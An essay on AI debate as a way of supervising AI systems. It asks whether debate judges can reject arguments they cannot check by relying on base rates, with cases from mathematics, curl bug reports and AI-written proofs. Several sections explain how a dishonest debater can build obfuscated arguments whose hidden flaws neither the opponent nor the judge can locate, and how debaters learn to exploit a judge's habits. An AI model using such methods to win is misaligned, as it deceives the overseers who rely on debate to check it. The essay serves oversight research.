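# Whether AI debate judges can reject arguments they cannot check by relying on base rates

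## AI debate and arguments that nobody can refute

AI debate is a proposed way to supervise AI systems on questions whose answers people cannot find or check by themselves. Two AI systems defend answers to the same question and attack each other's arguments, and a judge weaker than either of them picks the winner. The judge can be a person or a model that imitates people's verdicts. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the idea at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018) to address a limit of ordinary training from human feedback. A person who cannot do a backflip can still recognize a good one, and can train a simulated robot to do one by rating its attempts. Rating stops working when an answer has a flaw too subtle for the rater to see. Irving and colleagues wanted a second AI system to find the flaw and point it out.

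In AI debate, two debaters see a question and each states an answer, possibly the same one. They take turns making short statements until they reach a fixed limit. A judge then reads the transcript and picks the debater who gave the most true and useful information. One debater's gain is the other's loss, so each aims only to win. Researchers usually study a match between an honest debater, who defends the correct answer, and a dishonest debater, who defends an incorrect one.

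Debate is mainly a method for training AI models, with the judge's verdict as the reward. In an example from *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk from the research group FAR.AI, a judge who is 75% confident in debater A's answer gives A a small positive reward and B a small negative one. Elizabeth Barnes, who ran debate experiments at OpenAI, told the podcaster Daniel Filan in an interview that the debaters would probably be two copies of one model, and that a second model could learn to imitate the human verdicts so that people need not read every transcript. A single debate proves little, but the hope is that a model with enough practice at winning will learn to give correct answers, because those are the ones it can defend. After training, its developers can skip the debate and use its opening answer. The judge's habits therefore matter well beyond any one question,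 because the debaters will learn to do whatever the judge tends to reward.

### Why a weak judge might be enough

Irving and colleagues based AI debate on the claim that in this game it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. They treated the claim as an empirical matter but gave reasons to expect it to hold. Suppose Alice and Bob are debating where the judge should go on holiday, and Alice proposes Alaska while Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. They never discuss the beaches, the weather or the price of flights. The judge sees only one line of argument from an enormous tree of possible ones, but each debater had an incentive to pick the line that hurt the opponent most, so the outcome is evidence about the whole tree.

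The same idea works for long calculations, through recursion. Suppose a debater states how many prime numbers there are below a billion. The debater must also state how many lie in each half of the range, and the two counts must add up to the total. If the total is wrong, at least one of the two counts is wrong too, and the opponent picks a wrong one to dispute. The debater then splits that half in the same way. After about thirty rounds the dispute has shrunk to a single number, so the judge can settle the original question with some addition and one easy test of whether that number is prime. The smaller claims that a debater splits a larger claim into are called subclaims, and a subclaim small enough for the judge to decide directly is called a leaf.

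Irving and colleagues also proved a general result of this kind. With perfect play, a debate before a judge of modest computing power can settle any problem in PSPACE, a class that includes many problems that would take astronomically long to solve directly. The proof allows the debaters unlimited computing power, which matters because the opponent in the prime-counting game has to know which half has the wrong count. *AI safety via debate* also gives the example of a proof thousands of pages long, in mathematics the judge has never seen. The example assumes that Alice already knows where the first mistake is. She says it is Lemma 23.8 on page 1729, and the debate narrows from there to one inference that the judge can follow.

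### The physics debates

In the second half of 2019, a team at OpenAI tried debate with people in all the roles. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe debates on questions from the book *Thinking Physics*. The questions are short, need little calculation and are easy to get wrong. One is whether the water level falls, stays the same or rises when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. The debaters understood the physics and the judges did not. The team wanted judges to find the correct answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes with the transcript.

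In free-form debates, dishonest debaters dodged questions, changed the subject and shifted the meaning of their words, using "the iceberg" to include the trapped air in one sentence and exclude it in the next. The researchers added rules to prevent this. Debaters had to state explicit subclaims, the debate had to narrow to one disputed subclaim at a time, and a debater could question an earlier copy of the opponent that did not know how the debate had gone since. Human players had to approximate the copying. These changes seemed to help with evasion and ambiguity.

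They did not help with arguments too big for either debater to understand. Under the team's rules, if one debater made an argument and the other could not point out a flaw in it, the judge was to assume the argument was correct. A default like this is hard to avoid, because the judge cannot check the argument and has only the opponent's objections to go on. But a dishonest debater has an obvious way to exploit it, by making a long argument that is slightly wrong.

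Barnes ran into this problem while debating both sides of a question about how far water squirts from two pipes. Barnes was confident that, friction aside, the distances had to be equal, since otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. The dishonest side argued from Bernoulli's principle, by which pressure is lower where a fluid moves faster. It claimed that the pressures in the pipes differ and that higher pressure pushes water further, so one pipe squirts further. As the honest debater, Barnes was pretty sure this was wrong but could not say where the error was. The team did not want to rely on the judge finding the perpetual motion argument more convincing, because they doubted that a judge could weigh two large arguments against each other in a field the judge does not understand. Having the judge decide one very small claim looked more likely to keep working as the questions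 got harder.

### Obfuscated arguments

Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* that a dishonest debater can often build an argument with a fatal error that is very hard to locate. By December 2020 the team regarded this as the main unsolved problem with debate. Here, an obfuscated argument means an argument for a false conclusion in which neither debater can feasibly locate the error. In the cases Barnes and Christiano describe, both debaters know that the conclusion is false. The argument has only a few flawed steps among a great many sound ones, so checking steps at random is unlikely to find a flaw, and the honest debater can say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

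Experts fairly often know that a conclusion is false but can't find the flaw in the argument for it. They reach the right answer by a shortcut, or by a feel for the subject that comes from working many problems, and neither helps them find the flaw when the opponent's argument takes a different route.

Constructing such an argument takes little skill, at least in formal logic. Suppose a dishonest debater must defend a false claim F. The debater picks an unrelated statement A that is about as likely to be true as false, then offers the subclaims that A is true and that A implies F. Exactly one subclaim is false (the implication if A is true, the first subclaim if A is false), so nobody who is unsure about A can tell which. If asked to support either subclaim, the debater repeats the method with a new statement, B or C. The false subclaim again rests on one true and one false subclaim, while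 the true one rests on two true subclaims. After ten levels, there are 1,024 subclaims at the bottom level, and only one is false. An honest debater who has to guess at every level finds it about once in a thousand debates. The dishonest debater can make the argument without knowing which one it is.

Barnes and Christiano give a looser method for debates in ordinary language. The debater picks a subclaim that would probably be true if the answer were right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The subclaim should sound like something an honest debater would say and be substantial enough to support the answer if the judge accepts it. After several rounds, the debater has either a true claim to defend or a set of useful false ones.

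### Two arguments about RSA-2048

Barnes and Christiano illustrate the judge's predicament with RSA-2048, a very large number that is the product of two primes. Finding those primes is extremely hard, although it is easy to show that they exist, because fast tests can distinguish a prime number from a composite one (a number with smaller factors) without finding any factor.

The debate is over whether RSA-2048 has any prime factors smaller than itself. The honest debater runs a primality test, which returns "composite", and backs it with a two-part proof that a certain lemma is true and that the lemma implies the test never errs when it calls a number composite. The dishonest debater says that the number has no such factors and also gives a two-part proof, claiming that there are none below some number X and none above it. The dishonest debater chooses X so that the two ranges look equally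 likely to contain a factor.

Both halves of that second proof sound like ordinary mathematical statements, and together they do imply the conclusion. The honest debater knows that at least one of them is false and cannot say which. Someone who could reliably tell which side of X to object to could ask the same question again with a new X, halving the range each time, and would have factored RSA-2048 after roughly a thousand rounds. (Strictly, the search has to stop at the number's square root. A composite number always has a factor no larger than that, and a matching one at least as large, so with no upper limit the honest debater would always know which half to attack.)

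The honest debater can then say only that the other proof must contain an error in some unknown place, because the primality test shows that the number is composite. The dishonest debater can likewise say that the proof about the primality test must contain an error, because the case-by-case proof shows that the number has no factors. If the judge asks for more detail, each debater expands the disputed steps into smaller ones. Both debates end at a narrow statement that one side calls correct and the other calls only very probably correct. Every such statement is true in the honest proof and almost every one is true in the dishonest proof, so a judge who samples a few will nearly always find only true statements in both. A judge who could check them all would not need a debate, because each debater could write out the whole proof.

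Barnes and Christiano do not think that this example would defeat a debate judge. The two proofs look very different, and the honest debater could plausibly persuade the judge that mistakes in a proof about a primality test are much easier to find than factors of RSA-2048. If so, the opponent's failure to find a mistake is some evidence for the honest proof, while the honest debater's failure to find the factor is very little evidence for the opponent's proof. In the physics debates, they saw no comparable difference that would help a judge tell the arguments apart, and as far as they could tell, they could build an obfuscated argument of this less conspicuous sort for every question they had studied.

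Barnes told Filan that the team had not robustly shown that last finding by experiment. They had written several such arguments, looked them over, and concluded that a debater could get good at producing them with practice. Barnes also thought that familiarity with a field helps a judge spot them. An elaborate argument about forces looks suspicious to someone who knows that an argument from energy is usually simpler. But Barnes would have no such instinct in quantum physics, and a debate judge is assumed to have little instinct for the subject.

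Theorists have since made the problem precise and solved part of it. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) defines it as a situation in which the dishonest debater has a strategy that takes little computation but forces the honest one to solve an intractable problem to win. The paper's protocol avoids this under certain stability assumptions. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives stronger guarantees for the same class of questions, which debaters can break into subclaims stably enough that a few small errors do not change the conclusion. Questions outside that class are still vulnerable to arguments that nobody can refute.

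### Dismissing the argument without finding the error

Mathematicians often judge a proof unlikely to be right before anyone has found a mistake in it. The best-known case is P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Many people have announced proofs. The complexity theorist Richard Lipton wrote in *p vs np proof claims* (2021) that all of them are incorrect and that he expected this to continue. His colleague Scott Aaronson explains in *Ten Signs a Claimed Mathematical Breakthrough is Wrong* how he decides within ten minutes whether such a proof is worth reading.

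Under the proposed base-rate rejection, a debate judge refuses to credit an unchecked argument because most arguments of its kind have been wrong. An unchecked argument is one that the judge has not verified and in which the opponent has not shown an error. A base rate is the share of past cases of a given kind that turned out a given way, such as the share of claimed proofs that were correct. Barnes and Christiano looked for a feature that would identify obfuscated arguments and could not find one. A judge who relies on the base rate does not need to tell a bad argument from a good one that looks just like it, provided that bad ones are common enough. However, the judge goes back to assessing a large argument as a whole, which the 2019 rules were meant to make unnecessary.

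There are three difficulties, each discussed in the following sections after the rule itself is settled. The first is that nobody has a base rate for a new question. A judge ruling on an unfamiliar design or new research has nothing like the decades of failed proofs of the same statement that mathematicians can look back on.

Debaters also choose how complex their arguments are. If the judge distrusts arguments of a certain length or structure, a dishonest debater training against that judge has a strong incentive to learn to write another kind. A base rate that was accurate when measured can therefore be wrong by the end of training.

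Finally, honest arguments can be complex too. In the same physics debates, Barnes and Christiano found that the argument for the correct answer could also have dozens of subclaims, and that an error in any one of many of them would be enough to invalidate it. A judge who rejected every argument like this would also reject correct answers.

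## Deciding when an unrefuted argument should be rejected

Whether a judge should credit an unchecked argument depends on how common sound arguments of that kind are, and on how likely the opponent was to find an error if there was one. Bayes' theorem combines the two. Suppose one debater has made a long argument and the opponent has attacked it without showing a mistake. Then:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(unrefuted if sound) / P(unrefuted if flawed)

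Odds here are the probability that the argument is sound divided by the probability that it is flawed. The prior odds come from the base rate, and the posterior odds also take the failed attack into account.

Suppose 5% of arguments of this kind are sound, as might be true in a field where nearly all claimed proofs have been wrong. The prior odds are 1 to 19. Suppose also that sound arguments survive an attack 95% of the time (in the other cases the opponent persuades the judge of an error that isn't there) and flawed arguments survive 10% of the time. The ratio of these survival rates is 9.5, so the posterior odds for an argument that survives are 9.5 to 19, or 1 to 2, and the probability that it is sound rises from 5% to 33%. If flawed arguments survive 90% of the time instead, the ratio is only about 1.06, and the probability rises from 5% to 5.3%. The table also shows this calculation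 for a kind of argument that is sound half of the time.

| Share of arguments that are sound | Share of flawed arguments that survive attack | Probability that a surviving argument is sound |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 33% |
| 5% | 90% | 5.3% |
| 50% | 10% | 90% |
| 50% | 90% | 51% |

If a judge starts out 50% confident that an argument is sound, and opponents miss nine flaws in ten, the lack of a refutation raises that confidence only to 51%. The judge then has too little confidence to rely on the argument, but no reason to think it is wrong. To reject an argument on base rates, a judge needs to know that well under half of similar arguments are sound, and merely finding long arguments suspicious does not establish that.

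### What the opponent's silence is worth

In *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, Stephens (2011) works out when failing to find something is evidence that it isn't there. Someone who looks outside a cabin and sees no bear tracks in the snow has some reason to think that no bear has visited, because a bear would probably have left tracks. The inference fails if nobody looked. It also fails if a friend staying at the cabin always covers up bear tracks, because the snow would then look the same either way. In a debate, the opponent has every incentive to look for flaws in an argument, so the worry is that the debater who made it has obfuscated it enough to hide any flaws.

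Flawed arguments can survive checking even when nobody is hiding the flaws. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter for AI-written proofs in which one component proposes errors and another decides whether each is real and serious, roughly as a debate divides the work between opponent and judge. The study used fairly weak models to imitate problems beyond the checker's own ability. With the filter set to reject no more than 5% of valid solutions, the best version using one of these models rejected about 90% of invalid solutions to problems from the Putnam mathematics competition, but only 62% of invalid solutions to research-level problems. If 5% of the submissions were valid, a Putnam solution that passed the filter would have about a 33% chance of being right, and a research proof about a 12% chance.

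Other checkers have done about as well or worse. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) tested a checker on 100 mathematics papers containing 109 errors that the papers' authors later corrected. Eight runs of the checker still missed roughly 40% of these errors, compared with about 10% of the errors in competition proofs. Human reviewers can miss far more. *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* describes an experiment in which a journal sent reviewers papers with nine major errors deliberately added, and the reviewers found an average of 2.6.

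Nobody designed the flawed proofs in these tests to defeat the checker, so an obfuscated argument's chance of surviving is presumably 90% or more. The rate also depends on how capable the writer is. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty checkers in AI training, cites a checker that rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a stronger one. The same checker rejected 49% of the correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6% for the easiest quarter, so it may also be wrong to assume that sound arguments survive 95% of the time. If sound arguments survive no more often than flawed ones, the opponent's failure to refute an argument is no evidence that it is sound.

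Judges have a further reason for caution when the debaters are two copies of one model, as Barnes expected they would be. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), a paper on using AI models in economic theory, notes that if a proposer and a checker share a mistaken lemma, the checker will not catch it. Similarly, if one debater writes a bad step, its copy is likely to find the step convincing.

An honest debater with a sound argument would therefore like to show the judge that any flaw would have been found. Barnes and Christiano list three ways this can fail: the claim may be false, it may be true without the debater knowing it, or the debater may know it only from having seen many similar arguments and be unable to convey that experience to the judge. In all three cases the judge has little to rely on except the base rate.

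### Spot checks

A judge could also check a random sample of steps. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and, if it is flawed, exactly one of them is wrong. A judge who checks 50 steps of a flawed argument has a 5% chance of finding the error. If the argument had a 5% chance of being sound beforehand, finding no error raises that chance to only 5.2%. To have a 95% chance of catching the flaw, the judge would have to check 950 steps, nearly the whole argument.

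This assumes that the judge never makes a mistake about a step. A judge who wrongly objects to 1% of correct steps, and checks 50 steps per argument, would object to at least one step in about 40% of sound arguments. That error rate is not pessimistic. In the honest arguments from the physics debates, Barnes and Christiano found that the judge would often need to be at least 99% confident about a leaf to favor the honest debater, which they thought was probably too much to ask.

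Sampling works when an argument's conclusion can be wrong only if many steps are false. If at least 100 of the 1,000 steps had to be false to overturn the conclusion, 50 random checks would find at least one of them more than 99% of the time. This is why Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if a random search would expose its flaws, either because the argument is small or because its conclusion would survive a few errors. For other arguments, finding no errors in 50 checks should barely move the judge's estimate from the base rate.

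### Setting an argument aside and ruling against its conclusion

So far the question has been whether the argument is sound. A debate judge has to decide whether the answer is correct, and a correct answer can have a bad argument behind it. The formula that connects the two comes from Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, a paper about estimating the risk of catastrophes:

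P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

Here X is the claim and A means the argument is sound. In the paper's example, a report estimates the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one in a thousand chance that the report's reasoning is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is, the overall chance of catastrophe is just over one in a million. Nearly all of that risk comes from the possibility that the reasoning is flawed.

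If X is the answer that a debate argument supports and A means that the argument is sound, then P(X|A) is 1, and the probability of X depends mostly on P(X|not A), the chance that the answer is correct even though the argument fails. A new proof that P is not equal to NP might have a 5.3% chance of being sound. In William Gasarch's third poll on the problem, which Hemaspaandra published in *SIGACT News Complexity Theory Column 100* (2019), 88% of 124 respondents believed that P and NP are different. If a failed proof is no evidence either way, a judge who shares that confidence should put the probability that they differ at 0.053 + 0.88 × 0.947, or about 89%, even though the proof is very unlikely to be sound.

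A judge who sets an argument aside returns to roughly the prior for the answer. Ruling against the conclusion is a much stronger step. Mathematicians who dismiss a claimed proof normally only set it aside. When the computer scientist Norbert Blum announced a proof that P is not equal to NP, Aaronson (2017), in *HTTPS / Kurtz / eclipse / Charlottesville / Blum / P vs. NP*, immediately predicted that it would fail. He explained that experts can react this way because they know the history of such claims, even if they don't know that the proof contains an error. He also had technical reasons to doubt that Blum's kind of method could work, which a debate judge would usually lack. Within days, experts noticed that Blum's reasoning, if valid, would also prove something known to be false about a different function. The proof therefore had to contain a mistake, which another reader then found. None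 of this was evidence that P equals NP, and the problem stayed open.

A debate judge who has to name a winner can't leave the question open. If debaters lose whenever the judge doesn't accept their argument, rejecting Blum's proof would mean awarding the debate to the side that says P equals NP, which 12% of Gasarch's respondents believed. The problem can arise even without a lopsided prior. Suppose an answer has a 50% chance of being right before the debate, the argument for it has a 5.3% chance of being sound, and a flawed argument is no evidence either way. The answer is then 53% likely to be correct. A judge who correctly concludes that the argument is almost certainly flawed, and therefore rules against the answer, will be wrong slightly more often than right.

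The best defense of ruling against the answer is that a flawed argument in a debate is evidence that the answer is wrong. Honest debaters can often give sound arguments and dishonest ones never can, so a flawed argument probably came from the dishonest side. If answers with flawed arguments were correct only 20% of the time, the same calculation would give the answer a 24% chance of being correct, and ruling for the opponent would be reasonable. But the judge would then need a base rate for answers as well as one for arguments. Ord and colleagues warn that P(X|not A) is generally even harder to estimate than the chance that the argument is flawed. The judge can't get this rate from mathematics either, since people often write bad proofs of true statements.

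In *When No Reason For Is A Reason Against*, Eva and Hartmann (2017) prove that a related inference, from the lack of a good argument for a claim to the claim being false, can be valid. The person making the inference must be unsure how many good arguments exist, and the more there are, the more likely it must be that the claim is true and that someone finds one. A judge might reason that a capable debater with a correct answer would have found an argument short enough to check. But Eva and Hartmann point out that the same inference also works against the opposite claim. In the dispute over the factors of RSA-2048, both debaters offered long proofs that the judge could not check, so the lack of a short one counts against both.

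A designer has to choose a rule for rejecting arguments and, separately, a fallback verdict for the judge to give after rejecting one. The judge can rule for the opponent, decide on the other evidence, or leave the question open. Deciding on the other evidence is close to what Scott Alexander recommends in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*. The essay describes reading crank histories of the ancient world, then the rebuttals, then the rebuttals to the rebuttals, and finding each completely convincing. If false arguments are as persuasive as true ones, persuasiveness is not evidence, and the right response is to keep one's prior. Alexander could rely on the consensus of professional archaeologists, but a judge in a debate about a question nobody has answered before may have no such prior. In that case, leaving the question open is the only fallback that isn't a guess.

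### How sure the judge has to be

A probability doesn't settle the verdict until the judge knows what each kind of mistake costs. Let p be the probability that the answer is correct. If the judge accepts it, the expected cost is (1 − p) times the cost of a false acceptance. If the judge rejects it, the expected cost is p times the cost of a false rejection. Accepting is cheaper when

p > cost of false acceptance / (cost of false acceptance + cost of false rejection)

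The same threshold is standard in machine learning, where Elkan's *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001) is the usual source for it.

If a debate is about whether a new valve is safe to install in a chemical plant, and installing an unsafe valve is nine times as bad as turning down a safe one, the judge should accept the valve only if it is more than 90% likely to be safe. With an even prior and an argument that the judge has set aside, the probability is about 53%, so the judge should say no. That verdict depends on the stakes as well as the base rate. If the two mistakes were equally bad, the threshold would be 50%, and the same evidence would narrowly favor installing the valve. A debate designer should distinguish "this is probably wrong" from "this is too risky to accept without a check", because they call for different evidence.

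Rejecting a valid argument can also do more harm than accepting an invalid one. Nie and colleagues were considering a search for new mathematical results, where valid proofs are rare and losing one is a serious setback, so they capped false rejections and left the remaining candidates to human experts. With a 5% base rate and their best research-level figures, an expert would read between eight and nine proofs for every valid one. That workload is tolerable for a journal, but relying on experts would defeat the purpose of a debate judge, which is used because people can't check the arguments.

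When verdicts serve as training rewards, false acceptance looks worse than false rejection. Gupta and Joshi found that false rejections mostly deprive a model of something to learn from, whereas a false acceptance that the model can learn to trigger may ruin the training. In one experiment they describe, a checker wrongly accepted answers that contained the word "python". The model trained with it solved 0.6% of problems on the first attempt, compared with 85.6% for a model trained with an accurate checker. A debater could similarly learn to win with obfuscated arguments, which favors a high threshold for accepting an unrefuted argument.

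However, their evidence comes from training a single model against a checker. In a debate, if the judge rules for the opponent whenever it cannot check an argument, every false rejection of an honest debater also rewards a dishonest one. The dishonest debater can then learn to win by insisting that a long argument must have a flaw somewhere. Leaving the question open avoids this because neither debater gains. But the debaters then learn nothing from that question, and the questions the judge leaves open will tend to be those with the longest arguments.

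## Taking a rejection rate from mathematics and software security

A judge who rejects arguments on base rates has to know how often arguments of that kind have been sound. Mathematicians have a rough figure for claimed proofs of famous problems. The programmers who maintain curl, a free tool for transferring data over the internet, have a better one for reports of security flaws, because they check the reports and record the results. Both groups have at times had good reason to doubt a claim before reading it. But the share of sound curl reports fell by two thirds and recovered within about two years, and the success rate of AI-written proofs has also been changing quickly.

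### What mathematicians infer without checking the proof

Aaronson wrote his ten signs of a wrong proof in 2008, after several people asked him about a preprint that claimed a fast algorithm for deciding whether two networks have the same structure. He replied that the preprint somehow did not seem plausible enough to be worth his time. Three readers wrote in to say it looked good, and then its author withdrew the claim. The signs use only a paper's text, because Aaronson thought that judging papers by their authors obviously risked elitism.

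Two of the signs come close to refuting an argument. If it would also prove something much stronger and perhaps false, or if it conflicts with a known impossibility result, it very probably contains an error even if nobody has found it. Aaronson once spent four months proving an impossibility result and could later reject papers that violated it without reading them. Other signs are circumstantial, such as not using TeX (the standard typesetting system for mathematics), spending pages on textbook definitions, ignoring earlier work or dwelling on the philosophical implications. Techniques that seem too weak for the problem are the hardest sign to apply, but often the one that settles the matter. Aaronson compares this to being blindfolded by a friend in Boston, driven around for twenty minutes and told that you are in Beijing. You can see Chinese signs and cannot immediately prove your friend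 wrong, but you are more likely to be in Chinatown.

Aaronson credits the TeX test alone with catching at least 60% of wrong breakthroughs. This casual estimate is the share of wrong papers that lack TeX, which is easily confused with the figure a reader wants, the share of papers lacking TeX that are wrong. Suppose 100 of 2,000 claimed breakthroughs are right, and five of those 100 lack TeX. The test then flags 1,140 of the 1,900 wrong papers along with the five right ones, so a flagged paper has less than a 0.5% chance of being right. Of the 855 papers that pass, 95 are right. Passing therefore roughly doubles a paper's chance of being right, from 5% to 11%, but the paper is still very probably wrong.

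The example assumes that 5% of the claims are right. That figure comes from *Quick tests for checking whether a new math result is plausible* (2011), by the mathematicians David Bailey and Jonathan Borwein. They wrote it just after a German mathematician had announced a proof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem, and the proof already looked unsound. They suggest that readers who have not yet looked at a major proof by an "unlikely source" should give it no more than a 5% chance of being correct. If the paper also shows some of the known signs of a wrong proof, they would assume that it is wrong until someone proves it right. They add five signs to the list, including that the paper thanks no real expert for comments on an earlier draft, and that the final step relies on earlier results without showing that they apply.

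Bailey and Borwein give no count to support the 5%, and the figure depends heavily on the qualifier "unlikely source". A mathematician can tell an unknown amateur from a specialist with a record of correct theorems, but a debate judge has no such distinction to use if both debaters are copies of one model.

Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist who has written a book about P versus NP, says in *P v NP Papers Galore* (2025) that he receives about one attempted proof a month, and had received seven in the previous two weeks. He says these papers "rarely (really never)" offer new insights. If a reader has seen 200 such papers and all were wrong, the true share of correct ones is unlikely to be above about 1.5%. This estimate applies to the next paper if it comes from the same kind of author.

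Fortnow also knows how these papers go wrong. Some assume that any fast algorithm would have to search through a huge space of possible solutions, which is what they need to prove. Some present an algorithm that works on a small test case. The rest reinterpret the problem in physical or philosophical terms. A new paper of a familiar type probably has a familiar mistake, so an expert who dismisses it is relying on more than the base rate. A judge who copies these experts but has only the percentage has weaker grounds for rejection than they do.

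### Two correct proofs that experts passed over

In 1952 Kurt Heegner, a German radio engineer with no university post, published a solution to a problem that went back to Gauss. The problem concerns the number systems formed by adding the square root of a negative whole number to the ordinary fractions. Heegner proved that in exactly nine of these systems every whole number factors into primes in only one way. Specialists believed that the proof had a serious gap and did not accept it. Soon after Heegner died in 1965, Alan Baker and Harold Stark each proved the theorem, Stark by a method that had much in common with Heegner's. In 1969 Stark showed that the gap in the 1952 paper was minor and could be filled.

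Thomas Royen, a retired German statistician, proved the Gaussian correlation inequality in 2014. One case concerns darts that land in a bell-shaped scatter around the center of a target. If a circle and a rectangle share that center, the chance of hitting both is at least the chance of hitting the circle multiplied by the chance of hitting the rectangle. Experts had tried to prove the general statement for decades. Royen typed his proof in Microsoft Word and published it in a little-known journal, and few people noticed until two Polish mathematicians, Rafał Latała and Dariusz Matlak, wrote up the argument at the end of 2015. Natalie Wolchover reported in *Quanta Magazine* in 2017 that one expert, Bo'az Klartag, had received three claimed proofs in a single email, including Royen's. Klartag checked one, found a mistake and set the other two aside for lack of time.

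Klartag's decision was clearly a base-rate rejection, and a reasonable one given how many earlier proofs had failed. Heegner's case is more mixed, because the specialists thought they knew where the problem was. Royen would also have failed the TeX test. Aaronson named the physicist David Deutsch and the computer scientist Lov Grover as rare exceptions to the test, and a reader immediately added the topologist Cliff Taubes.

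False rejections may be more common than two famous cases in about sixty years suggest. People know about these two only because someone eventually returned to the proofs, and nobody can count the correct proofs that were rejected and never reread.

### How the curl rate fell and recovered

The curl project began paying for reports of security flaws in April 2019. *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026) describes a talk in which Daniel Stenberg, curl's creator and lead developer, estimated that about one report in six used to be right. A reporter could earn $500 for a minor flaw and up to $10,000 for a critical one. By mid-2025, the project had paid more than $90,000 for 81 genuine vulnerabilities.

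By then the rate had dropped. In *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), Stenberg wrote that only about 5% of that year's submissions were genuine, and that about 20% were "AI slop", reports that someone had generated with a chatbot and apparently not checked. Each report occupied three or four members of the security team, perhaps for half an hour and sometimes for as long as three hours. Even if only three people spend half an hour on each report, a 5% rate means 30 hours of work per real vulnerability.

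Stenberg had signs for spotting these reports, as mathematicians do for bad proofs. According to Brockmeier, the reports were too polite and too long, in perfect English, with three bullet points to a paragraph. Some were still convincing. A report from May 2025 described an attack on curl's handling of HTTP/3, a protocol for loading web pages, and included output from a debugging tool. The supposedly faulty function did not exist, and the debugging output was fake. Stenberg admitted to wasting far too much time on it.

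In the talk, at the start of February 2026, Stenberg put the rate at one report in 20 or 30. The project had stopped paying for reports on January 31. He explained in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) that this was meant to reduce the number of bad ones. By April the team was confirming 15 or 16% of reports, at least as high a share as in 2024, before the slop arrived. Reports were coming in about twice as fast as in 2025, and nearly all showed signs of AI use. In October Stenberg (2026) announced fixes for 22 vulnerabilities in a single release.

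Better AI tools probably explain most of the recovery. The end of the payments may also have discouraged careless reporters, although Brockmeier notes that Stenberg's first data suggested it "may not make much difference". A maintainer who decided in January to reject every report that looked AI-written would have had good evidence for that policy, but by April it would have rejected nearly every genuine vulnerability.

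The curl team knows about the recovery because it never adopted such a policy. If it had started closing AI-written reports unread in 2025, its records would have kept showing a rate of about 5%, because it would have confirmed no reports that could change the figure. Similarly, once a debate judge stops crediting a kind of argument, it will not learn that those arguments have become more reliable unless someone else keeps checking a sample of them.

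The rate also depends on what counts as being right. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026) reviews 45 findings from an AI tool that searches code for vulnerabilities. The team confirmed five as vulnerabilities, or 11%, which was below that year's average for ordinary reports. Another 36 were real bugs that did not threaten security. The starting estimate should therefore be 11% when judging whether a finding is a vulnerability, but 91% when judging whether the code is faulty.

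### AI-written proofs in 2026

Mathematicians went through a similar change with AI-written proofs. In January 2026 Tony Feng, Trieu Trinh and colleagues reported using Google's Gemini to look for solutions to 700 questions by the mathematician Paul Erdős that a public database listed as open. Experts reached a definite verdict on 200 candidate solutions that an AI checker had already passed. They judged 137 fundamentally flawed. The other 63 were technically correct, but 50 of them answered a misreading of the question, and only 13 answered what Erdős meant to ask. That success rate, 6.5% of the 200, is close to Bailey and Borwein's 5% for unlikely sources.

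Most of the 13 were not new. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) counts only five seemingly novel solutions, and *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) counts four. A debate judge who only wants the correct answer need not care about novelty, but the 50 misreadings matter. Those proofs were valid, but a judge who accepted them as answers to the original questions would have been mistaken.

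In February, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues posed ten questions from their own research whose answers they had not made public (*First Proof*, 2026). Liu reports that an internal OpenAI model got about five right, and that most assessors accepted six solutions from a Google DeepMind research agent. The organizers did not grade that batch themselves. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes how they then ran four AI systems on ten new problems and had expert referees grade the 39 solutions. For seven problems, at least one system produced a proof that was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions.

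Each problem had up to four attempts, so seven out of ten is not the chance that a given proof is right. *ProofCouncil* (2026) gives results for two of the systems on the nine problems it analyzes. ProofCouncil itself, which makes many calls to existing models, solved six, and GPT-5.5 Pro, answering a single query, solved four. When Barkallah and colleagues turned the same batch into a test for proof checkers, they dropped one system whose proofs each contained many errors and filtered the rest. Of the 16 proofs they kept, three were correct. A judge who wanted a base rate for correct AI proofs in June 2026 could have taken 67%, 44% or 19% from the same batch. The lowest figure partly reflects the filtering, and all three reflect the choice of problems, since the organizers had tried the problems on several strong models beforehand and no model had solved any of them.

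The referees did notice that the AI systems tended to work through the routine parts of their solutions in meticulous detail and pass quickly over the hardest steps, sometimes by appealing to "standard arguments" or citing papers that did not contain the result. Bailey and Borwein had warned about the same thing in human papers. This sign is more directly connected to error than typesetting is, because a proof can fail at a missing step. However, a judge can use it only if it recognizes which steps are hard.

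Later in the year, AI companies began releasing major results with proofs in Lean, a language in which a small program can check every step. In August OpenAI published solutions to ten open problems, all with Lean proofs. In November, Liu reports, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found working with Claude. He released it in Lean, reportedly in about 17 million lines, with a short explanatory note. People have announced false proofs of the hypothesis for generations. A judge who relied on that record, or who distrusted any argument too long to read, would have rejected this proof too.

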